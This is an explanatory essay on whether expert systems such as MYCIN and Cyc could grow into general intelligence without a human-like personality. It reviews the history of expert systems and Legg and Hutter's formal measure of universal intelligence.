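# Whether expert systems can grow into general intelligence without a human-like personality

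## The argument and the terms it uses

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in one field with knowledge its builders collected from human experts, usually in the form of if-then rules. The first ones, in the 1960s and 1970s, worked on chemistry and medicine. Researchers have wondered since then whether such a program could grow into a general intelligence, competent at a wide range of tasks, if its builders kept extending it to new fields, and whether it would then have anything like a human personality. According to an old argument, it could become generally intelligent this way and would not have a human-like personality.

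MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on meningitis and blood infections, shows how uneven expertise can be. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. Yet MYCIN had no information about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestine, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described such programs as "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually unable to recognise their own limits.

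The doctor at the keyboard may be worse than MYCIN at choosing antibiotics, but she knows that cholera patients need fluids. She can also drive home, cook dinner, argue with an insurance company and pick up a card game after one explanation, though she does most of these things less well than a specialist would. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws a similar contrast in chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

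### Four premises

On the view at issue here, MYCIN differs from the doctor mainly in range, and builders can supply range. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Expertise is reliable success at goals in an environment.
2. Builders can add goals and environments one after another.
3. Success over a wide enough range of goals and environments is general intelligence.
4. No step in this process requires a human personality or human emotions.

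Therefore general intelligence can arise without a human personality or human emotions.

In premise 1, an environment is whatever a system acts on and gets observations from, such as a game, a website or a hospital ward. A goal is an outcome by which people judge the system's success there, whether or not the system wants anything. The premise therefore defines expertise by results in a particular environment. As *The Expertise Level* (2022) puts it, nobody thinks less of an expert plumber for being a terrible carpenter. The same paper asks whether a system that performs at expert level understands what it has done, a question premise 1 deliberately leaves out. Legg and Hutter defend leaving it out because understanding matters to them only so far as it measurably affects performance.

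Premise 2 is a claim about engineering. Early AI programs tended to fail on cases their programmers had not anticipated, and the obvious explanation was that the programs lacked knowledge. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) describes how some researchers responded by narrowing the subject until they could write down everything relevant to it, which led to expert systems, while others tried to write down common sense itself, which was the plan behind the Cyc project. Anyone who accepts premise 2 thinks that narrowing the subject was a reasonable way to start, because a builder who has finished one subject can go on to the next.

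Premise 3 is a definition, and a fairly mainstream one. After comparing ten definitions of human intelligence, Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites a similar definition, which equates generality with the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. That version depends on both the number of tasks and the target level, and "wide enough" specifies neither. MYCIN meets a very high target on one task, while the doctor meets a modest target on thousands.

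Under premise 4, a system does not need emotion to succeed. Testing this means listing everything a system needs to succeed and checking whether emotion is on the list. The test is easiest to follow in a case simple enough for the list to be complete.

### A game with two coins

Legg and Hutter use a toy example they call the Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, the player guesses whether they will show zero, one or two heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise, and then the game repeats.

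The environment here is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. The player observes how the coins landed and receives a reward of either a dollar or nothing, and the goal is to collect as much money as possible. A policy is the player's rule for choosing its next guess based on what it has seen so far. With fair coins, the chance of exactly one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and two heads are a quarter each. The policy "always guess one" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and "always guess two" earns 25. No policy averages more than 50 cents, so one line of code can play this game optimally.

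The rule "always guess one" is also brittle. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, exactly one head comes up in 18% of rounds and two heads in 81%. The rule's earnings then drop to 18 cents a round on average, while always guessing two would earn 81 cents.

A programmer can write a policy like that by hand, which is roughly what the builders of expert systems did. Most AI systems today get their policies from training instead. Developers usually train a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs through a long chain of simple arithmetic, with adjustable numbers called weights at every stage. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person choosing each one, by changing them a little at a time in whatever direction improves the outputs.

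Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A network that learns the coin game this way starts with arbitrary guesses. After each round, the procedure adjusts the weights to make guesses that earned money more likely. With fair coins, the network should end up guessing one nearly every time, without being given the odds.

A language model is a neural network trained first on text. Pretraining adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) across an enormous body of writing, much of it by people. Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers and usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. A language model may never have played the Two Coins Game, but its pretraining text probably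 included probability textbooks. A user can describe the rules and the tosses so far in plain English and take the model's reply as its guess.

### Two meanings of "broadening"

Now suppose the builders want a player that can handle a hundred pairs of coins, each pair with its own colour and bias. They could measure every pair, work out the best guess and store it in a table (for red coins guess one, for blue coins guess two, and so on). This is broadening by accumulation, in which a system covers more tasks because someone adds separate knowledge or training for each. With the table, the system plays all hundred pairs as well as any player could, but the table doesn't help with a new pair that has no entry, such as a green one.

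Alternatively, they could write or train a policy that keeps count. It guesses two heads when more than two thirds of the flips so far have landed heads, no heads when fewer than one third have, and one head otherwise. (The upper threshold is two thirds because, at that bias, one head and two heads are equally likely, at four ninths each.) The counting policy wastes some money on each new pair until it has seen enough flips, but it works on green coins and on any other pair whose two coins share a bias. This is broadening by transfer, in which a method that works on some tasks also works on others.

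If someone tests both players only on the hundred known pairs, the table wins. So we cannot tell from a high score over many tasks which kind of broadening produced it, which makes premise 3 hard to assess. Legg and Hutter raise the same problem about IQ tests. A computer with only a collection of special-purpose algorithms for spotting patterns in shapes, continuing number series and solving verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. But they do not rule out accumulation in principle. They would count a gigantic look-up table as intelligent, however inefficient, if it succeeded across a huge range of environments.

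Transfer also comes in degrees. The counting policy can adapt to an unknown bias, but only in a game whose rules its programmer knew in advance, and it cannot play cards. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) ranks this kind of adaptation, to "known unknowns" within a set task, well below what it calls extreme generalization, the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Anyone who asserts premise 3 has to say how much of that ability "general" includes.

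People have defended the breadth half of the argument under both meanings. The best-known case for accumulation is Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), which proposed writing a broad base of everyday knowledge by hand. They estimated that this would take about two person-centuries of work and $50 million. Even they saw accumulation as a way to get started. They expected that once the program had enough knowledge, it would learn faster by reading, and later by making its own discoveries. They also thought that connecting hundreds of existing expert systems would fail, because each one simplified the world differently to suit its own task. A factory scheduling program, for example, might have no way to work out which jobs a milling machine could still do after someone drilled a hole through its base plate.

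In *Essentials of general intelligence*, the AI developer Voss (2002) argued that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, and that already having many of them is little evidence of it. He thought much of the effort spent coding specific skills would be wasted, since a general learner could pick them up largely by itself. He admitted that flexibility weakens performance on individual tasks, since Deep Blue, other things being equal, would not have become chess champion if its designers had also built it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients.

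The engineer Eric Drexler's proposal does not fit neatly under either meaning. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services, including one that develops new services. Earlier studies had assumed a single agent with something like a mind. In his EA Global talk, also published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in "artificial general intelligence". In the coin game, the equivalent would be the colour table plus a routine that measures any new pair and adds the missing row. Each row is still separate knowledge, but nobody has to write it by hand.

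### Two meanings of "without personality"

Personality roughly means lasting differences between individuals in how they tend to feel, think and behave. People who say that a general intelligence would lack a human-like personality may mean that it *need not* have one, which is true if at least one possible general system lacks it. Or they may mean that it *will not* have one, which is a forecast about the systems people actually build.

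In the coin game, someone who loses eight rounds in a row may get annoyed, inspect the coins or start guessing wildly, depending on temperament. The counting policy has no part that functions as annoyance, and it doesn't seem to need one. So for this game, at least, a good player need not have human emotions. A language model playing the game might remark that it is having a rotten run of luck. That remark would be part of its persona, the character that a language model portrays in its output. The model has a persona even though winning the game doesn't require one. Whether anything deeper lies behind the remark is a separate question.

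The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known defence of the "need not" claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are close neighbours in that space. An artificial mind could lie far outside the cluster. It need not care about food, injury, offspring or reputation, and its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom's thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This thesis is about what is possible, and it covers only goals, which are just part of what people usually mean by personality. Bostrom also claims that an AI with a simple goal of this kind would be easier to create than one with human-like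 values and dispositions, which is closer to a forecast.

In an essay on making robots conscious of their mental states, John McCarthy (1995) wrote that robots will need some features of human consciousness but not others, and he argued that designers should not give them human-like emotions. Legg and Hutter treat emotion, like understanding, as relevant only if it affects performance in some well-defined environment, and they allow that it might.

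Different evidence would refute each meaning. To show that "need not" is false, a critic has to find some ability that general intelligence must include and that nothing without emotions could have. "Will not" is much easier to refute, since one general system with a human-like personality would be enough. Even if all four premises are true, they support only "need not", because premise 4 covers only what the process requires, not what else it might produce. "Will not" depends on a further premise that the methods people actually use to broaden their systems don't introduce a personality. Bostrom himself describes a case in which that premise would fail. A digital intelligence that engineers copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them even after further work had made it far more intelligent than the original.

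## Expert systems: how they worked and what happened when they were broadened

Premise 2, that builders can add goals and environments one after another, has a long engineering record because people built expert systems this way, one rule at a time. Each system had three parts: rules that held what the experts knew, facts that described the case, and a program called the inference engine that applied the rules to the facts. The engine contained no knowledge of medicine or chemistry, so MYCIN's builders at Stanford were able to remove the medical rules and use the remaining shell, which they named EMYCIN, to build advisers on other subjects.

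### One rule and one consultation

One of MYCIN's rules, put roughly into English, is that if the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that the experts chose by judgement to show how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. It is not a probability, because 0.6 for a conclusion does not imply 0.4 against it.

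MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, starting from the question and working back to the evidence. The engine's first goal was to choose a treatment, which required identifying the organism to be treated. It therefore collected every rule that drew a conclusion about an organism's identity, including the *Bacteroides* rule, and checked that rule's conditions in turn. If the facts didn't include a stain result, the engine prompted the doctor for one. An answer of "gram-positive" eliminated the rule, and the engine moved on to the next. When a condition was the conclusion of another rule, it became a new goal. If the doctor asked why the program needed a fact, it displayed the rule it was working on.

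Suppose a second rule, about where the infection entered the body, supports *Bacteroides* at 0.4. MYCIN lets this rule close 40% of the gap that the first one left:

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

The order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which can never exceed 1. If the doctor is only 0.8 sure that the organism is anaerobic, the engine multiplies the first rule's factor of 0.6 by 0.8, the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. The rule then contributes 0.48, and the total falls to about 0.69.

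The formula treats every rule as independent evidence. Three rules that each support a conclusion at 0.4 combine to 0.784, even if all three restate the same laboratory result. A new rule can therefore distort conclusions that the older rules got right. Whoever adds it has to know the other rules well enough to notice, which is manageable with fifty rules but very hard with five thousand.

### How good the expertise was

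A first evaluation of MYCIN was encouraging but hard to interpret. According to *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, the evaluation was not blinded, so bias could have affected the results, and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each case. The team therefore ran a blinded study, reported in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). Eight meningitis specialists judged prescriptions for ten cases without knowing who or what had written them. MYCIN supplied one set, and nine human prescribers, from a medical student to infectious-disease faculty, supplied the others.

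The judges found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings, which is effectively a tie. No prescriber reached 70%, as the experts disagreed with one another so often that a perfect score was hardly possible.

MYCIN never went into routine clinical use. The best evidence from daily commercial work comes from XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered a DEC computer as a list of parts, and XCON checked the list, added whatever was missing and worked out how to fit everything into the cabinets. It chained forward, starting from the order and applying rules until the design was complete. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that DEC had been using and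 extending it since 1981. By the end of the decade, the company credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year.

XCON also became hard to maintain. It grew from fewer than 800 rules to about 6,200 by 1987, when DEC's staff were changing roughly half of them every year, largely because the company's products kept changing. This work kept XCON able to configure DEC's computers but didn't enable it to do anything else.

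### Brittleness

Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau that ends in a cliff. People also reach the limits of their expertise, but their plateau is wider and the slope beyond it is gentler, because they can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try basic electronics, then an analogy with leaking water pipes, and finally hitting the device. A program for diagnosing skin disease has no such general knowledge, so it might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

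How much a program's lack of common sense matters depends on its job. In draft notes on MYCIN, McCarthy (1983) wondered whether it needed to recognise an absurdity such as a pregnant two-year-old boy, and answered "Probably not." The program didn't know that people have bodies, yet its prescriptions were good. But in the abstract of *What is common sense and what programs need it*, McCarthy (1983) wrote that general intelligence does require common sense, and that until programs have some, a person must use his own to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation. By that reasoning, MYCIN's good scores were partly due to the doctors who decided which cases to give it.

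Adding rules can fill gaps in an expert system's knowledge, but only if its notation can express what is missing. For McCarthy's cholera patient, someone could fix the problem with a rule that cholera patients need fluids. But McCarthy also pointed out that MYCIN could not answer a question such as what would happen if the doctor gave this patient penicillin, because it could not represent events unfolding over time. The notations he knew of described an event by the new situation it produced. They had no good way to express two processes running at once, such as an antibiotic killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid.

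After reading a draft of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper, McCarthy (1987) wrote to ask them whether someone could add knowledge of such matters to MYCIN as new rules, or would have to rewrite it from scratch with a new ontology, meaning a new set of the kinds of things the program can refer to. He also asked, "Will everything have to be rewritten every five years?" He guessed that MYCIN needed a new foundation but that its rules could be carried over more or less intact. If he was right, premise 2 holds for expertise but not for the foundation beneath it.

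The letter also contains a problem about a horse at a birthday party. A system knows about horses and about children's parties but has no information connecting them, and someone proposes bringing a horse to give rides. The system must work out whether this horse is suitable for children of that age, whether they take turns while the others watch, and what to do about the frightened ones. To answer, it has to combine the two bodies of knowledge itself. A hundred subjects form 4,950 pairs, so writing out every connection beforehand soon becomes hopeless.

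### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Even within a single subject, getting the knowledge into the program was slow because experts could not simply recite their rules. As Lenat and Feigenbaum described it, the half-built system made mistakes, the experts corrected them, and most of the rules accumulated through those corrections. The work was manageable because the tasks were narrow. For many useful tasks, between 50 and 1,000 rules were enough for competence, and doubling that number brought the system most of the way to full expertise.

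Ordinary statements turned out to be harder. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) discusses the sentence "Grebes have small wings." The wings might be small in absolute terms, small for an aquatic bird, or small compared with the rest of the grebe. The paper identifies six readings and gives each its own place in its notation. The intended one is that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of aquatic birds. Someone entering the sentence into a computer has to notice all six readings, although a human reader settles on the intended one without noticing the others.

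### The bet on breadth

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum drew two conclusions from this experience. Lenat had built programs that made discoveries in mathematics, and Feigenbaum was one of the creators of the chemistry program Dendral. Their first conclusion, the knowledge principle, is that a system understands and acts with great competence "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear." They counted concepts, methods and rules of thumb as knowledge, along with facts.

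Their main example was Dendral, which worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one compound with the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut this to 14,715,814, rules for reading a mass spectrum to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data then left one. Dendral did not need a better search method because its knowledge of chemistry ruled out almost all the candidates.

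On its own, the knowledge principle favours specialist systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum stressed the word "specific", and thought that only a small part of what a system knows could apply across fields without losing most of its power. Their second conclusion, the breadth hypothesis, holds that when specific knowledge runs out, intelligent performance "often requires the problem solver to fall back on increasingly general knowledge", or to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields, or both. They called it a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for the knowledge principle.

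They also predicted a point at which reading would replace hand-coding as the main way to add knowledge. Hand-coding adds knowledge at a fairly constant rate, however much a program already knows. Learning should speed up as knowledge grows, because new information is easier to absorb when it resembles something familiar, so they expected it to become the faster method eventually. This is one of the earliest explicit versions of the claim that enough breadth changes what kind of system a program is. In the coin game, the equivalent would be builders filling in the table row by row until it was large enough for the program to start adding rows itself.

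Experience with two of his own programs gave Lenat reason to believe in the threshold. AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for exploring them. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. Both produced results that surprised him, then stopped producing new ones. He had expected to run short of computing power, but concluded that the programs had too little knowledge to continue. His remedy follows only if that diagnosis is correct, and two stalled programs are weak evidence for it.

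Lenat and Feigenbaum also estimated the threshold. Three rough estimates of what an adult knows were close to a million concepts. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Another, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, assumed four new memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program would need between 20% and 50% of the total, because a listener who keeps missing references is not much use in conversation. They expected hand-coding and learning by reading to take about a decade each and to produce a system with human-level breadth and depth. They called the evidence "overwhelming" for the knowledge principle, "strong" for the breadth hypothesis and "suggestive" for finishing within the century.

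### Cyc

Lenat had already launched Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. The plan he and his colleagues published the next year called for a small team to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained people would add the other 30,000 or so, mostly by copying the entry for a similar article and editing it. Lenat and his colleagues estimated that the whole job, at a paragraph per person per day, would take about 150 person-years.

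The team used the articles to find facts that writers assume readers already know. The first article, on coke (the fuel), said that people use it to extract metal from ore. It left out that the products of industrial processes are normally worth more than the inputs, and that half a lump of coke is still coke. The team wrote down such facts and moved each one to the most general concept it was true of, so almost everything they had written about irrigation ended up under "transporting". A decade later, Lenat (1995) gave more examples of facts that had to be entered into Cyc, including that you have to be awake to eat and that you can't remember events that haven't happened yet.

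Lenat and colleagues took one test case from McCarthy, the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St Helena" and "Wellington was saddened." To infer that Wellington had heard the news, a program needs the knowledge that people react only to events they are aware of, and that news of famous people travels. To explain why anyone would carry the news to him, Lenat and colleagues built a tree of human goals, with survival and emotional well-being near the top and curiosity, love and vengeance lower down.

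So Cyc needed a lot of information about human emotion, which it stored in the same form as its information about coke. The design didn't require Cyc to feel sad or want revenge. Lenat and Feigenbaum mentioned personality as a feature of the display, in the form of simulated tour guides "with distinct personalities" who might help users navigate the knowledge base. This is consistent with premise 4, but a program has to become general before it can show that general intelligence needs no emotions.

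At the time of the 1985 plan, each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. Lenat and colleagues expected the number to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand, and said that if it did not, they might have to reorganise the knowledge to stop it exploding in size. Lenat did not think success was certain. A profile titled *Doug Lenat* quotes him on seizing any "2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works."

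By 1995 the team had put in a person-century of work. *CYC*, Lenat's progress report from that year, counted roughly 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-written axioms. By then the project had left the consortium and become a company, Cycorp. MIT Technology Review's undated profile *Cycorp* describes the program asking its own questions based on what it already knew, and says Lenat hoped it would eventually read without help.

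Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project, collects Lenat's forecasts. Around 1990, Lenat expected Cyc to start learning largely by itself by 1995. In 1995, he expected this within ten years. In 2001, he predicted that internet volunteers would help Cyc reach 100 million assertions by 2007, when it would know about as much as a typical person. None of this happened. The table compares the 1987 estimate with Liu's figures for the whole project.

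| | Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate | Outcome according to Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | about 200 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | about $200 million |
| Time | about a decade of hand-coding | 40 years |
| Size | under a million concepts | about 30 million assertions |
| Learning by itself | once hand-coding had supplied enough knowledge | no sign of it |

In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc essentially complete, and a company called Lucid began selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get back candidates with a chain of reasoning for each. The product was useful, but to build it Lucid had to add new medical knowledge and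 a new interface, much as the maker of any expert system would have done. Liu found no commercial use where Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage over ordinary expert systems.

Cyc's reasoning also departed from the plan. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that knowledge was all there was to intelligence, and that a standard program could apply it without any sophisticated new control structure. But Cyc's general-purpose reasoner was too slow for such a large knowledge base. The team kept adding faster reasoners for particular kinds of question, and Cyc came to depend on more than 1,100 of them. According to Liu, Cycorp switched off the most general reasoner in 2010 because it slowed the system down so badly.

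### Why it failed, and what that refutes

It is hard to believe that Cyc was simply still too small. In 1995 it had about ten axioms for each concept. At that ratio, a million concepts would need about ten million assertions, and Cyc went on to collect three times as many. The comparison is rough, since later assertions may have been more specialised than the early ones. But the amount of knowledge the forecasts called for kept rising as Cyc grew, and a forecast that can always be revised in this way predicts little.

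Cyc's costs also provide little evidence that existing knowledge made new knowledge easier to add. If it had, the price of an assertion should have collapsed as Cyc grew. Liu estimates that it stayed near $5 from 1990 to 2010 and fell to about 70 cents after 2015. That sevenfold drop is substantial, but most industries get cheaper with practice, and Liu suspects that the later entries were easier because they came from business customers who had already written their rules down. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Cycorp published little after 1995 and never tested Cyc on public benchmarks, so the case against Cyc rests partly on a lack of published results.

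The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had predicted a deeper problem in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. He argued that what a statement means depends on who uses it and in what circumstances, and that a system understands its subject only by taking part in the world the subject belongs to. A store of sentences alone would therefore understand nothing. Cyc's failure is consistent with Smith's argument, but also with typing being too slow or logic being the wrong notation, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Language models, which learn mostly from text, now easily handle sentences like the one about Wellington, so handling such sentences can't require taking part in the world.

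Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, separates the question of whether a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world from the question of how to encode and use it, which the project treated as one. Wolfram, who built a large store of computable knowledge himself, agrees "wholeheartedly" with Lenat that the knowledge is needed. Lenat chose to encode and use it through logic, an approach that Wolfram traces back to Aristotle and Leibniz. The failure of that approach is not evidence against the need for knowledge.

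Lenat's last defence moved in this direction. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), published in the year he died, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, such as explaining its reasoning and weighing arguments for and against a conclusion. They argued that Cyc was strong in many areas where language models were weak, and proposed joining the two. Cyc would check a language model's output for errors, and the model would suggest new assertions for Cyc. This is a reasonable case for using explicit knowledge as a component, but it implicitly gives up the idea that such knowledge would start growing by itself. Marcus adds in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that critics rarely give Cyc credit for still being in business after 40 years, which is a fair point about the company but doesn't bear on the threshold.

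Other researchers have also kept the useful part of the idea. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, said in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context, have affected most people's lives. More than 50 researchers met at a 2025 workshop to plan a successor, and the resulting paper, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, calls for an open collection of knowledge modules that other applications can use. The plan doesn't depend on the collection eventually starting to read on its own.

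The record of expert systems supports premise 1 and weakens one version of premise 2. Builders could write down enough knowledge to match specialists. They could also keep adding subjects, but each addition had to fit everything already there, and after 40 years they were still paying people to make the additions. Adding more hand-written knowledge made the knowledge base bigger but did not produce general intelligence.

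Cyc left the breadth hypothesis largely untested because it tried only one way of acquiring breadth. Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered a few others in 1987, including one they listed as "If only our neural net were big enough," and dismissed them as wishful thinking by colleagues who wanted intelligence to be simple.

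## Intelligence as success across many goals and environments

Under Premise 3, general intelligence is success over a wide enough range of goals and environments. Cyc's team instead measured its progress by counting assertions, but nobody can tell from that count how intelligent a program is. Legg and Hutter, two AI researchers who later worked at Google DeepMind, turned the definition in Premise 3 into a formula, which required them to decide what "wide enough" means.

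### From a definition to a formula

Their informal definition involves an agent, environments and goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions. At each step it sends an action to the environment and gets back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter set an agent's goals only through rewards. They considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent could have only one. Explaining the goal in words would exclude every agent without language, including dogs and cats. Rewards work for all of them, much as treats do in animal training. In a narrow sense a dog's goal is always to get more treats, but a trainer can use treats to teach it many different tricks. Similarly, a tester only has to change what the environment rewards to set a new goal. The agent doesn't have to want the reward or even notice it. For example, the one-line program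 "always guess one" doesn't use its rewards in the Two Coins Game, but it still gets a score.

The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence". Σ adds up the results over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate, including any random events, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. The Two Coins Game needs a small change to fit this definition, because a player could win unlimited points by playing forever. Suppose a correct guess earns half a point in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, which limits the total to one point. With fair coins, always guessing one has a V of 0.5, and always guessing two has a V of 0.25. The early rounds are worth the most, so an agent that takes a hundred rounds to learn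 the game has almost nothing left to win.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Almost certainly, no short program can print a given string of a trillion random digits. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Even if they could, no agent would do better on average than any other, by the no-free-lunch theorem. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would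 be the wrong answer on an IQ test.

An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if she says no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots her. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might have said no and survived. Adding up results over all environments, with the simple ones weighted most, limits the effect of this kind of luck.

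### Two specialists and a generalist

Suppose only three environments exist: a coin game with a complexity of 2 bits, a maze with 5 bits and a board game with 8 bits. Real games would need far longer programs. The three weights are 1/4, 1/32 and 1/256. One specialist plays the board game perfectly and scores nothing in the other two environments. Another plays the coin game perfectly and scores nothing in the others. A generalist gets half the available reward in all three.

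| Agent | Coin game (weight 0.25) | Maze (weight 0.031) | Board game (weight 0.004) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-game specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.143 |
| Coin-game specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The generalist easily beats the board-game specialist but loses to the coin-game specialist, even though the latter is useless in two of the three environments. The generalist would have to score about 0.88 in every environment to overtake it. This is because Υ weights the environments rather than counting how many an agent can handle, and here the coin game has 88% of the total weight.

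Adding more simple environments changes the result. With twenty more 5-bit mazes, the generalist's score rises to 0.455 while the coin-game specialist's stays at 0.25. The generalist therefore wins when the weight is spread over many environments, because a specialist can win only if its one environment carries a large share of that weight.

Most specialist jobs carry almost no weight in Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add about 10^−301 to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a crude learner that records which rewards followed each action, usually repeats the action with the best rewards so far and occasionally tries something at random. The learner would be hopeless at chess, but it has the higher Υ because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. They then improve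 it by letting it remember more of its history and plan further ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible Υ. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen and picks the action with the best expected reward, but no computer could run it.

None of these improvements adds knowledge about a particular environment. By this measure, bundling a hundred expert systems adds almost nothing to intelligence, while a better way of learning adds a great deal. But a human doctor's medical skill counts for just as little. Legg and Hutter suspected that people, whose brains are largely specialised for processing input from their own senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The AI researcher Yann LeCun goes further and denies that human intelligence is general at all. The measure covers all computable environments, a much wider range than most people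 have in mind when they call someone generally intelligent.

### Objections to the formula

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very short program. The complexity K therefore depends on the choice of "reference machine", the imaginary computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. That is usually harmless when measuring complexity, but a few extra bits change the weights by a large factor. The coin game and the board game differ by six bits, so one has 64 times the weight of the other. On a machine that swapped their complexities, the board-game specialist would score 0.25 and the coin-game specialist 0.004.

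The computer scientist Bill Hibbard showed that the measure is biased unless something restricts the choice of reference machine. Hutter himself later strengthened this objection with Jan Leike. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), they proved that for any computable policy, however foolish, some reference machine gives it nearly the maximum score. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between these would have little effect on the ranking of intelligent agents. They also admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one. Their suggestion seems reasonable in practice, since nobody would pick a machine with chess built in except to criticise the measure. But it leaves people to decide which environments count as simple, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

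*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper on making decisions with missing data, accepts the informal definition but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. This objection does not affect Premise 3, which requires success over a wide range but does not require that success to be reduced to a single number.

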